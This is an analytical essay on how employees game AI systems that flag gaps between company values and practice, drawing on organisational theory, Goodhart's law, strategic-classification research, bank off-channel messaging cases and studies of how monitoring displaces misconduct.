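# How employees game AI systems that report gaps between company values and practice

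## What a value-gap detector does and how staff learn what it reports

A value-gap detector is an AI system that compares what staff do with the values their company states, and reports differences. It reads chat, email, tickets and meeting transcripts. Employers have long used surveys for the same purpose, but surveys collect what people believe or wish to say about themselves, while messages record some of what they did. Staff write those messages, though, and once they learn what triggers a report, they may change their conduct or game the system. Gaming means making a report less likely to appear, or to be acted on, without changing the practice behind it. Staff can move conduct to places the detector does not read (channel-shifting), produce the words it counts as good (performed compliance), or trigger so many reports that reviewers miss the ones that matter (flooding).

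### Stated values and practice

The distinction between stated values and practice comes from the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. According to infed's profile *Chris Argyris*, they argued in 1974 that people hold two theories of how they act. The espoused theory is how people say they would behave. The theory-in-use is what governs their behaviour, and it is mostly tacit. In a company, the espoused theory corresponds to a stated value, a principle the company says it follows, and the theory-in-use corresponds to practice, the rule people's conduct follows. A manager can break a stated value every week and sincerely believe they follow it. A practice is a rule, such as habitually holding tickets back, rather than a single incident, such as one late ticket.

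Argyris claimed that nearly everyone he studied worked from much the same theory-in-use, which he called Model I. People following it try to win, avoid embarrassment and protect themselves and others, partly by leaving awkward facts unstated. Withholding bad news before a deadline fits this pattern. But Argyris and his associates did most of the research on these models, which is a reason for caution about "nearly everyone".

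*When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2020), by Sull and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to measure the gap between companies' stated values and their practice. The researchers collected the official values of more than 500 large organisations and compared them with 1.2 million employee reviews on Glassdoor, a site where people rate their employers. They gave each of a company's values equal weight, so innovation counted for 25% at Charles Schwab, which lists four values, and 5% at Quicken Loans, which lists nineteen. For each value, they ranked companies within their industries by this weight and compared the ranking with how favourably employees wrote about that value. They found no meaningful correlation across nine common values, and the coefficients for four of them (collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity)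 were slightly negative.

This result shows that an outsider can learn almost nothing from a company's published values about how employees see the place, so a board has a reason to want some other instrument. It doesn't prove that companies betray their values, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Companies that list integrity and companies that don't could behave equally well, and the correlation would still be zero. Glassdoor reviewers also choose to write, and they give opinions about conduct rather than records of it.

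### From a message to a consequence

The example throughout is an invented software company with 2,000 employees. One of its stated values is raising bad news early, but in practice team leads wait until after release to disclose known defects. The company runs a detector that reads chat, email, tickets and meeting transcripts and reports any defect left unlogged for five working days.

Suppose an engineer mentions in the team's chat that the export function drops records, and the team lead answers that it can wait until after the release. Nobody opens a ticket. The detector collects the exchange, along with everything else in the four sources. If they had talked in a corridor instead, the detector would have no record of the exchange, and none of the later steps could make up for that.

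Next a language model has to judge whether there is a gap. It must work out whether the message describes a defect or a feature request, whether the lead knew, and whether an existing ticket covers the same fault under another name. It also needs a standard to compare the conduct with. "Bad news is raised early" is too vague to apply consistently, so somebody at the company has turned it into a rule that a known defect goes into the ticket system within five working days. Sull and colleagues recommend translating abstract values into expected behaviour in this way because it gives staff something they can act on. But staff can also meet the rule without warning anyone, for example by filing a ticket with a vague title on day four.

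The threshold comes next. It is the level of evidence or severity at which the detector sends a report. In the example, it combines the five-day limit with a minimum model confidence that the defect is real and unlogged. Suppose staff mention 400 defects in a month and leads hold back 60 of them past the limit. If the detector catches 80% of those 60 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 340, it sends 65 reports, of which 17 are false. A higher confidence requirement would reduce the false reports but cause the detector to miss more of the held-back defects.

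When the detector finds a gap, it sends a report to a person, called the recipient. Routing is the rule that determines who gets which report. This one might go to the lead, the lead's manager, compliance or, in summarised form, the board. A reviewer reads the report and decides whether to dismiss it, discuss it privately, raise it at an appraisal or open an investigation. Few people will bother to game the detector if its reports never lead to any action.

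Even a correct report and a sensible reviewer may not change the practice. Argyris and Schön distinguished single-loop learning, in which people fix an error but keep the goals and norms that produced it, from double-loop learning, in which they question those norms. The lead who opens the missing ticket and apologises has done single-loop learning. Double-loop learning would mean asking why a known defect counts against a team before release but not after, and the detector cannot require that.

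### What language can and cannot reveal

Researchers have been inferring culture from workplace messages for about a decade, and their work gives some idea of what the judgement step can deliver. The most thorough study is by Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues (2018), in *Enculturation Trajectories*, who analysed 10.24 million internal emails that 601 employees of a mid-sized American technology firm exchanged over five years. They sorted words into 64 categories, such as pronouns, negations and swearing. For each employee and month they computed the share of each category in the messages the person sent (call this distribution O) and in the messages the person received (I). Cultural fit is then

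fit = −log JS(O‖I), where JS(O‖I) = ½ KL(O‖M) + ½ KL(I‖M) and M = ½ (O + I).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much information it takes to get from one distribution to another. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is zero when a person writes exactly as their correspondents do and rises towards one as their styles differ more. The fit score rises as the JS divergence falls, so a higher score means a closer match.

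The measure predicted careers rather well. An employee at the 95th percentile of fit had a 48% chance of promotion to manager within three years, 2.7 times the chance of someone with low fit. Low-fit employees had a 46% chance of being forced out over the same period, four times that of the median colleague. The data come from one firm, and the design can't rule out that something else drives both language style and success, but the link is still surprisingly strong for a measure based on words such as pronouns and swear words.

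Srivastava and colleagues deliberately measured style rather than content, and compared each person with their correspondents rather than with a list of principles, so the measure does not track stated values. A team whose members all hid defects in the same easy tone would score as an excellent fit. In *Two-Sided Cultural Fit*, Lu and colleagues (2024) used email and survey data from a mid-sized technology firm. They found that matching colleagues' language was associated with reading the local culture accurately, while sharing the prevailing values was associated with the decision to stay or leave. If that holds more widely, the people whose messages look most aligned are good at working out what others expect, and would presumably also be the first to work out how a detector works.

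Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that some people put on a facade. They argue that keeping it up is tiring, and that people tend to end the strain by coming to accept the culture or by quitting. That seems plausible when someone has to pretend in every email for years. It applies poorly to a detector with a narrow rule, because a team lead only has to keep a handful of subjects out of writing.

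A value-gap detector needs a model that judges content, which is harder. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) gave seven language models 27,188 Slack messages from 43 people and asked them to estimate what each person knew. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, differed from the self-ratings of 27 participants by about 21 percentage points on average, and people who had written more were only slightly easier to judge. Newer models would probably do better, and self-ratings are an unreliable measure. Still, a person's motive for staying silent is unlikely to be easier to infer from chat than what they know. The detector in the example avoids this problem by checking whether a ticket exists and leaving the reviewer to judge the motive.

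Corritore, Goldberg and Srivastava (2020), in *The New Analytics of Culture*, advise strongly against using measures like theirs to select, reward or punish individuals or teams. They give four reasons: individual predictions are much less reliable than averages, culture is only one influence on performance, managers trust algorithmic output too much, and relying on an algorithm can worsen bias against women and minorities. They also warn of creating distrust. They don't list gaming as a reason, perhaps because neither they nor the employer could link a message to a named person in their own studies, so employees had no reason to write differently.

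### What employers use in 2026

The broadest figures come from *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), based on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. According to the OECD's brief on the survey, 90% of firms in the United States have at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures include a lot of ordinary software, such as shift scheduling, and many of the tools involve no AI. The relevant tools are those that monitor the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a summary by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, puts their use at 55% of firms in the United States, 6%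 in Europe and 8% in Japan.

Most of these systems do not look for gaps between values and practice. Walmart, Delta, T-Mobile, Chevron and Starbucks use software from Aware, a firm that analyses employee messages, according to Fast Company Middle East, which relied on CNBC's reporting from 2024. In call centres, AI assistants track the tone, emotion and content of calls and suggest what to say next, according to Equitable Growth (2026).

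Burger King has tested something closer to a value-gap detector. Durbin (2026), in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*, describes a trial in 500 American restaurants of a system that can track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and share that with managers. These words are a countable stand-in for the value of friendliness. The company says the tool is for coaching, not for scoring individuals or enforcing scripts, and that the key words are one signal among many.

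At least one vendor, ScultureAI, sells something close to a full value-gap detector. Its Google Workspace listing, *Enabling organizations to embed company culture through private 1:1 behavioral coaching*, claims that its coach recognises behaviour that aligns or misaligns with key values and advises the employee privately. In *The AI breakthrough that's finally embedding and measuring culture change*, the company's chief executive, Rashbass, adds that such tools can give leaders metrics on things such as accountability and customer focus, and says that the purpose is not surveillance. These are a seller's claims, and Rashbass offers no trial results for the product. The design is still interesting because it uses the same messages to advise individuals and to give leaders aggregate figures.

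### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two observations from the 1970s explain why gaming should be expected. Writing about monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart noted that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Before the detector arrives, a count of unlogged defects may track how openly a team shares bad news. Once the count has consequences, leads will try to lower it, and it will track openness less closely. The American psychologist Donald Campbell, writing about social statistics, added that the more weight decisions put on an indicator, the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In the example, leads would tell engineers not to mention defects in chat at all, so news would travel more slowly than it did before the detector.

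Both laws describe general tendencies, so they can't be used to predict how large the effect will be or what form it will take. There appears to be no published field study of staff gaming a value-gap detector, so the evidence has to come from similar cases: employers who monitor messages or activity for other reasons, organisations that attach rewards or penalties to a measure, and complaint and compliance systems in which people rather than models do the reporting. These cases are informative because real staff had something to lose. However, they differ from value-gap detectors in what was measured and usually in how much judgement was involved, and staff can work out a simple counter more easily than a language model that interprets meaning.

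### How staff learn what gets reported

To game a detector, employees need some idea of what it reports, and the obvious source is formal notice. Some American states require employers to tell workers about monitoring, but workers may not learn from such a notice what triggers a report. They can also ask their manager. If the manager doesn't know, Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society suggests asking the IT department, since people there often switch the features on, in the Los Angeles Times' *As workplace surveillance explodes, workers learn the hidden ways employers are watching* (2026). Employees can also learn the criteria by using a coaching product like ScultureAI, because each nudge shows them which behaviour counted.

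Staff also learn what a system tracks from the consequences they face. The same article describes a pharmacist, Lannie Duong, whose performance evaluations questioned why she took so long with each patient, so she could hardly doubt that the clinic was counting minutes. Fixed limits are especially easy to learn. According to the Observer, Amazon's warehouse system issues automated warnings after more than 30 minutes of accumulated inactivity and starts a termination process after two hours. Workers who get a warning learn roughly where the limit is, and their coworkers soon learn it too.

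People can learn the wrong things from one another. Arianna Anaya, who taught college writing, found out that others could read her comments on student essays when a colleague printed them out and criticised their casual tone. Some months later the college did not renew her contract, and she doesn't know exactly why. Colleagues who hear this might conclude that people lose their jobs for a casual tone or for departing from the syllabus, and adjust to a rule that may not exist.

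That leaves trial and error, which seldom needs to be deliberate. In the example company, leads log some defects on day three and others on day eight because they are busy, and the detector reports the late ones. A lead who wanted to find the limit, and suspected it was between one and twenty working days, could do so by holding back five defects. The lead would hold the first for ten days, then halve the remaining range with each later one. This assumes that the detector catches every case and that the lead hears of every report. If the detector misses some cases, the search takes longer, because the absence of a report on day six might mean that the limit is longer or that the detector missed a message. If reports go to compliance and compliance keeps quiet, the lead may learn very little alone, but a few dozen leads comparing notes would still find the limit.

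## Estimating when gaming pays

A team lead who has found the five-day limit still has to decide what to do about it. Take a known defect that the lead would like to keep quiet until after the release. The lead can carry on as before and leave it unlogged, or change conduct and log it in time. The other three options are forms of gaming: talking about the defect only in person (shifting channel), opening a ticket with a title too vague to warn anyone (performing), and setting off so many trivial reports that reviewers stop reading them carefully (flooding). A rough way to compare the five is to estimate what each would cost the lead:

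cost of an option = effort spent or benefit lost + (chance of a report × chance that someone acts on it × penalty)

Suppose reports can lead to discipline. All the figures here are invented, and losses are in arbitrary units. The lead loses 10 by logging the defect, mainly because a known defect may delay the release and counts against the team. If the lead carries on, the chance of a report is 0.5, because staff mention about five in eight held-back defects in writing and the detector catches 80% of those. The chance that a reviewer acts on a report is 0.8, and the penalty is 50. The lead loses 2 by shifting, which cuts the chance of a report to 0.1 rather than zero because somebody may still write something down. The lead loses 3 by performing, which cuts the chance of a report to 0.2, and 4 by flooding, which halves the chance that a reviewer acts on a report.

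| Option | Effort or benefit lost | Chance of a report | Chance of action | Expected penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20 | 20 |
| Change conduct | 10 | 0 | – | 0 | 10 |
| Shift channel | 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 4 | 6 |
| Perform | 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8 | 11 |
| Flood | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10 | 14 |

The detector has made carrying on the lead's worst choice, but the best is still shifting, which here means moving the conversation into the corridor. Suppose shifting takes 7 units of effort instead of 2, perhaps because the team is spread over three time zones and has to arrange a call every time. Its total rises to 11, and honest change becomes the best choice at 10. Making the detector better at reading chat would not make honest change the best choice. If the chance of catching a lead who carries on went from 0.5 to 0.9, the total for carrying on would rise from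 20 to 36, but the total for shifting would stay at 6. The ranking also depends on who gets the report, since one that only the lead sees carries hardly any penalty.

### Why a larger penalty can favour gaming

A company that raises the penalty from 5 to 50 gets no more defects logged, and it stops seeing the ones that leads hold back. At a penalty of 5, a lead loses 2 by carrying on and 2.4 by shifting, so the lead doesn't hide anything. Once the penalty passes 6.25, the lead loses less by shifting than by carrying on, and shifting remains better for the lead than honesty until the penalty reaches 100.

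Even a penalty of 100 may not be enough, because a lead can combine shifting and performing. Suppose shifting cuts the chance of a report to a fifth and performing cuts what remains to two fifths, leaving a chance of 0.032. Doing both takes an effort of 5. At a penalty of 100, effort plus expected penalty comes to 8.2 for the combination, compared with 10 for either honest change or shifting alone, so the lead responds to the doubled penalty by gaming more thoroughly. Honest change becomes the best option only when the penalty exceeds about 156.

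The table also understates the burden of honest change because it sets an honest lead's chance of a report at zero. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of the defects that nobody held back, as in the earlier example, the burden of honest change is 12 at a penalty of 50, higher than that of performing (11) or the more burdensome kind of shifting (11). If an honest lead were as likely to get a false report as a lead who had shifted channel was to get a true one, no penalty would make honesty the less burdensome choice. This is plausible because honest leads write more about defects, which gives the detector more text to misclassify.

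### Jobs with several tasks

Economists have long known that strong incentives on a partial measure can do harm. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the standard treatment, covers jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks but not others. One of its examples is paying teachers by test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

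Holmstrom and Milgrom's cleanest result concerns a homeowner who hires a contractor. The contractor divides attention between something measurable, such as finishing on time, and something unmeasurable, such as courtesy or care over details. How burdensome the contractor finds the work depends only on the total attention it takes, and the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the unmeasurable part gets none. Any bonus for finishing on time then leads the contractor to attend only to that, so the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The proof requires that the contractor be willing to do some work without a bonus, which Holmstrom and Milgrom assume explicitly, and be able to shift attention freely between the two parts.

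When the two tasks compete less completely, the best incentive on the measured task rises and falls with

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much more effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of further effort on the unmeasured task rises. If effort on one task makes the other harder, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should weaken the incentive. If it makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and a stronger incentive is justified. In the software company, the detector can detect whether a lead opened a ticket, but mostly not whether the lead rang the support team to warn them. If writing a ticket normally prompts the call, discipline for late tickets does some good. But if the lead has only one spare hour in release week, time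 spent on tidy tickets leaves less time for warnings.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by reducing what people give up to do it. I think the second is more useful for a value-gap detector.

 

In the example, if the company stopped counting known defects against a team before release, the cost of logging one might fall from 10 to 5. Honest change would then cost less than shifting (5 versus 6), even with the same detector and penalty.

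A lead who logs every ticket but forgets to ring support has diverted effort rather than deceived the detector. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) makes the same distinction between the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom studied and behaviour that exploits classification rules to improve apparent performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can also cover manipulation of a measure, such as accounting figures. They note that if the manipulation wastes resources, the employer should weigh that waste against the real work the incentives encourage.

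### When a scoring rule brings real effort

*Strategic Classification*, a computer science paper by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), models such deception as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people. Contestant sees the rule and can alter the features it uses, but doing so reduces Contestant's payoff. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so Contestant alters the features only if the reduction is less than 2. In the paper's example, a school admits children according to the number of books at home, because that number is correlated with success at school. Parents who hear of the rule can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

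Jury wants to classify people by their original features. With a single score, it can do this by raising the passing score by as much as people can profitably fake. If an open lead scores 60 and anyone can fake 10 points, the company demands 70. Leads who honestly score 60 then have to fake 10 points to pass, which conflicts with the company's aim of encouraging openness.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when they had misjudged how hard it was for spammers to change their messages and there was little gaming. But a spammer who removes a malicious link defeats the purpose of the message, whereas a lead who stops typing about a defect loses very little. Their model also gives the person being classified no way to become a better candidate, and a company that installs a value-gap detector presumably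 hopes that some leads will change.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models people who can either game a measure or do the real work. In its example, a student divides a fixed amount of time between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework. An hour of studying adds 2 units of progress on both the test and the homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 on the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 on the homework alone. Cheating and copying each raise a single mark faster than studying does, but matching an hour of study on both marks takes 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in total. A teacher who weights the two marks correctly can therefore get the student to spend all the time studying. If cheating and copying each added 5 units an hour, they would match the hour of study in 48 minutes, and no choice of weights would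 get the student to spend all the time studying.

They generalise this into a test, which compares one unit of the effort the evaluator wants with the smallest amount of effort, spread over any actions, that does at least as well on every measured feature. If that smallest amount is below one unit, no rule that rewards higher scores can get people to put in the effort the evaluator wants. If it is exactly one unit, a weighted sum of the features can, so a more elaborate formula has no advantage. The proof assumes that people respond optimally and that the evaluator knows how effort turns into scores.

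The company could apply this by checking whether someone filed a ticket within five days and whether support staff knew of the defect before release. A real warning improves both measures. A vague ticket improves only the first and a boilerplate notice to support improves only the second, so a lead has to fake both the ticket and the notice. Adding more measures from chat would help much less, because a lead can improve all of them at once by keeping quiet.

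AI writing tools also weaken the defence, because if a language model drafts both the ticket and the notice in seconds, faking both takes little effort. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) covers machine-learning contests on Kaggle, a platform for data competitions, where AI has made mechanical work easier. In its model, contestants put too much effort into that work, which inflates their observed performance at the expense of the creative work the organiser values.

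### What the newer theorems add

When there is one score, one encounter and a cheaper way to game it, nobody has a reason to improve. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, prove that repetition can change this. In their model a person faces a series of tests, moves up or down a level according to the result, and earns more at higher levels. Honest effort and gaming raise the score equally, but only honest effort leaves something behind for next time. The person will never improve, whatever the tests, if

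(1 − βγ) c⁺ > c⁻

where c⁺ and c⁻ are the costs of raising the score by one unit through improvement and through gaming, β is the weight the person gives to the next period relative to this one, and γ is the share of an improvement that lasts until then. Suppose improvement costs 10 and gaming 2. With β = 0.95 and γ = 0.9, the long-run cost of improvement is 1.45, so a good design might bring it about. If only half of each improvement lasts, the cost is 5.25 and no design will. A lead who expects to change jobs next quarter has a low β and is a poor prospect for the same reason.

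The level of the standard also matters. Huang and colleagues find that, for an intermediate range of standards, people just short of the mark improve, people further away game, and people very far away do nothing. If this carries over, a team that usually takes seven days might make real changes to meet a five-day limit, while one that takes thirty might write vague tickets instead. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a suitable series of rising standards can bring people to any level through honest effort alone.

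That is encouraging, but in the model, teams start gaming from scratch every period. A team that has set up a private group chat for awkward subjects can keep using it, so gaming may get easier with practice, just as honesty does.

Huang, Alkarmi and Liu's *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) compares someone who never games with someone who never improves, assuming both choose whatever benefits them most at each step without planning ahead. If standards rise in small enough steps, the person who never games is guaranteed to do better in the long run. This is no longer guaranteed when gaming has a far lower cost than improvement or when the reward is very large, which agrees with the arithmetic on penalties. In the main simulation, gaming costs 0.75 per unit and improvement 0.80, a much narrower gap than a team lead is likely to face.

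Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, allow that people who raise their scores may become better qualified. With a single feature, they prove that the most accurate cut-off lies between the one for people who don't react and the one for people who only fake. So a company that expects some real change should raise its cut-off by less than Hardt and colleagues' approach would suggest. But the proof assumes that costs are linear and that the original relation between features and outcomes still holds after people react. A value-gap detector would probably break these assumptions. Under the second, leads who log defects on time to avoid discipline would have to be as open, on average, as leads who did so before the detector arrived, and Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that.

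In *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, Sharma and Sun (2025) assume that every reaction is a real attempt to improve. Under that assumption, a strict rule, which passes people only when it is safe to do so, works well because those it wrongly fails can make an effort and pass. They don't count that extra effort as an error. Where gaming is possible, an honest lead whom a strict rule keeps failing may well find faking easier than making that effort.

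None of these researchers observed employees being monitored by a system that detects gaps between company values and practice. Their theorems are best used to identify designs that can't work even in favourable conditions, such as a score based on ten chat signals that all improve when employees say less.

### Which variant of Goodhart's law this is

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can come apart from the goal behind it. All four could occur at the software company:

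- **Regressional:** the measure contains noise. The teams with the fewest reports are partly just lucky, so a company that promotes their leads is partly promoting luck.
- **Extremal:** the usual relation breaks down at extreme values. A team with few reports may be open, while a team with none may have stopped writing about defects.
- **Causal:** the company's own intervention breaks the link. If it had software open a ticket for every defect mentioned in chat, late tickets would vanish and their number would no longer indicate anything about the leads.
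- **Adversarial:** other people, with goals of their own, break the link.

A lead who games the detector is an example of the adversarial variant, specifically what Manheim and Garrabrant call the normal cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the money. The authority gives people a reason to care about its measure, and they find another cause of the measure that the authority overlooked. Here, people care because of the penalty, and the overlooked cause is where they choose to talk. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the term "Campbell's law" for people who exploit a measure without any such incentive.

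The right remedy depends on the classification. Averaging reports over a year instead of a month would reduce the effect of luck, but it wouldn't address leads who have moved their conversations to the corridor.

### What the formula leaves out

People's choices depend on conscience, resentment and habit as well as costs. If a lead thinks hiding defects is wrong, and that adds 5 to the cost of shifting, the total is 11 and honest change costs less, as it did when shifting became more awkward. Another lead may resent the detector and enjoy beating it, which lowers the cost of gaming. If harsh penalties turn leads of the first kind into leads of the second, they do more damage than the table shows. A lead may also carry on at a cost of 20 for months out of habit, because the team has always held defects back. One could put numbers on all of these, but a formula that can explain any behaviour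 afterwards is not much use for predicting it.

Few people know the chance of a report, and fear mostly changes their estimate of it. With the other figures fixed, shifting beats honesty as long as the chance of a report after shifting is below 0.2. The true chance in the example is 0.1, so a nervous lead who guesses 0.3 will log everything. After shifting ten times, a lead has about a 35% chance of never having had a report, and one who hasn't may conclude that the risk is zero.

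*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) models people who are unsure how a classifier weighs their features. They favour features they expect to matter a lot and are confident about, which may not be the ones the evaluator cares about. Leads who are unsure what else the detector reads would probably concentrate on the ticket deadline, so keeping the rules vague could steer them towards the easiest thing to fake.

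The company can estimate the chance of action from reviewers' records and ask leads what they lose by logging early. The chance of a report after shifting is much harder to estimate, because the company would have to count cases the detector missed. It therefore makes more sense to try a range of values than to trust one total. If leads do better with honest change only when that chance is above 0.2, and nobody can rule out 0.05, the company should plan for shifting.

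## Conduct that moves to unmonitored channels

A team lead who wants to keep a defect quiet can discuss it in many places the detector doesn't monitor. The easiest is a personal phone, because everyone on the team already carries one and the company can't read it. A call without a transcript works about as well. The lead can also ask someone the detector doesn't cover, such as a contractor, to keep the list of known faults in a private spreadsheet. If the company runs the detector only around releases, the lead can settle awkward matters between them. And since the rule covers only defects, a lead can log every defect on time but keep quiet about a slipping delivery date.

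In all these cases the lead still withholds bad news, but the number of reports falls, just as it would if leads had become more open.

### Off-channel messages in banks

The closest case is banking. Banks have to record what staff write and say about deals. Staff know this, but some use private messaging apps anyway. Using these apps for deals is itself a breach at a bank, whereas a lead at the software company who phones an engineer breaks no rule.

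For its *Multi-firm review into off-channel communications* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, asked eleven wholesale banks, large and small, for a year's data on breaches of their own messaging policies. Three banks reported none. The other eight reported 178, and three of those eight accounted for 131. Someone at director grade or above was involved in 41% of the breaches.

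The FCA relied on what the banks supplied and did not examine anyone's phone, so the figures include only breaches that the banks detected or staff admitted. This makes them almost useless for ranking the banks by conduct. The three banks with the most reported breaches averaged 44 each and the next five about 9, but the FCA warns that a high number may reflect good detection and that a low one doesn't necessarily mean the system works. The 41% is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the staff are directors, though it does show that juniors who skipped their training don't account for all the breaches. Some breaches may have been trivial, since a bank's policy can be stricter than the FCA's rules, which don't cover messages about the logistics of a meeting.

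Banks told the FCA that a serious breach could affect someone's bonus or promotion, or lead to dismissal. The FCA found no evidence that any bank had imposed the most severe penalties.

American regulators have been much harsher, at least towards firms. From fiscal year 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought 95 actions over firms' failure to keep off-channel messages and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The SEC penalized firms for missing records, whatever the messages contained. Its cases show that staff in a closely watched industry moved a lot of business onto private channels, but not how many of those staff had something to hide. Many may have just replied to clients on whatever app the clients used.

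In April 2026 the SEC said that these cases had identified no direct investor harm. It called them, along with some cases about crypto firms and securities dealers, a misallocation of its resources, in a passage quoted in Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025*. Firms that settled in January 2025 had already received much lighter terms than those that settled between 2021 and 2024, but the SEC refused to relax the older settlements to match, according to Cook and Ruppert's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Settlements*. The SEC's criticism concerns whether missing records hurt investors, so it has no bearing on whether staff moved their conversations.

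Cook and Ruppert are executives of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Sullivan's *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not* (2026) contrasts the SEC's shift with FINRA's continued enforcement. In February 2026 the brokerage firm Benjamin F. Edwards agreed to pay FINRA $750,000 over employees' text messages, as Jarvis reported in *Broker-Dealer Fined $750K Over Text Message Recordkeeping* (2026). In June 2025 FINRA had imposed $1.3 million in sanctions on Velox Clearing, whose chief executive and senior staff routinely did client business over WeChat. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the firm failed to keep more than 10,000 messages. A better detector would not have helped, because Velox's compliance staff had already flagged the problem and nobody acted.

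### How monitoring displaces misconduct

The banking figures can't show how much conduct moves to unmonitored channels because of monitoring, since nobody measured what staff did on those channels beforehand. Research on customs, air pollution and a small clerical job gives better evidence of cause and effect, but those settings are much less like a workplace with an AI system that reports gaps between values and practice.

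Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, studied importers in the Philippines. Private inspectors checked goods from nine Asian countries before shipment, but shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, so importers split or undervalued their shipments to stay under the limit. In 1990 the government lowered the limit without warning, first to $2,500 and then to $500. Yang compared imports from the nine countries with imports from all others, which needed no inspection. The share of the nine countries' imports arriving in shipments worth $500 to $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to imports from the other countries. The share going to export processing zones, which were exempt from both duty and inspection, rose by 2.7 points. Yang could not reject the hypothesis that total avoidance was unchanged.

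Some of this shift may have been legal, because a manufacturer could move into a zone and import materials duty-free. But more imports shifted where tariffs were higher, which suggests that importers wanted to avoid the duty, not just the inspection delay.

Yang's model also explains how a crackdown can increase the total. Let X be the duty at stake if an importer smuggles everything, s the share the importer does smuggle, v how steeply costs rise with that share, and F the fixed cost of setting up the method. The importer's gain is

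X·s − v·s² − F

The best share is s = X/2v, which yields X²/4v − F. Suppose method 2 has a higher fixed cost than method 1 but a lower v. Switching to it pays when

X > 2√( v₁v₂(F₂ − F₁) / (v₁ − v₂) )

The same reasoning applies to a team lead, with invented numbers. Suppose hiding all of the team's defects would be worth 8 to the lead. The lead can hint at them in company chat, with v = 10 and no fixed cost, or set up a private group on personal phones, with v = 5 and a fixed cost of 2. Hinting yields 1.6 and the private group 1.2, so the lead hints and hides 40% of the defects. The company then trains the detector to recognise hints, which doubles v for hinting to 20. If hinting were the only option, the lead would now hide only 20%. But hinting now yields 0.8, less than the private group's 1.2, so the lead sets up the private group and hides 80%. Reports about the lead would fall, even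 though the lead would be hiding twice as many defects as before the training.

People can also move conduct to times that aren't monitored. In the United States, many sites that monitor particulate pollution used to take a sample only every sixth day, on a calendar published by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, and there was no such gap around sites that took samples every day. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, but was almost zero when the same county had recently had clean air. On monitored days, local governments were also 10% more likely to issue an air-quality warning, which asks residents to pollute less.

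If leads behave similarly, they will shift to unmonitored channels most in the weeks when a known defect could delay a release, and a full-year average could easily hide the increase.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) provides partial support. It found that 35.7% of intermittent sites had worse air on average when they were offline, but it found no proof of malicious behaviour at any particular site. The office recommended keeping the schedule from wider circulation and checking the sites against other measurements, and the EPA agreed. The office also found 4% more fine-particle pollution when sites that normally operate every day were offline, which a published calendar can't explain. Agencies may be switching monitors off when they expect bad air, much as a lead might pause the transcript when a meeting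 turns to defects. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, found that a monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas.

Monitoring may also provoke a different kind of misconduct. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, Belot and Schröder (2013) hired 91 students for €20 each to identify the value and origin of 780 euro coins at home and return them at an agreed time the next day. One group worked without checks. For the other two groups, they checked one of the four boxes of coins. Students in the lenient group lost €1 if that box contained more than ten mistakes, and students in the strict group lost €15 if it contained more than two.

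The lenient check did not improve accuracy. Students in the strict group averaged 6.9 mistakes, compared with 10.2 for those without checks. (Belot and Schröder put the reduction at 40%, but these averages imply about a third.) Students in both monitored groups were about 35 percentage points more likely to be late than unmonitored students. Three students in each group stole coins.

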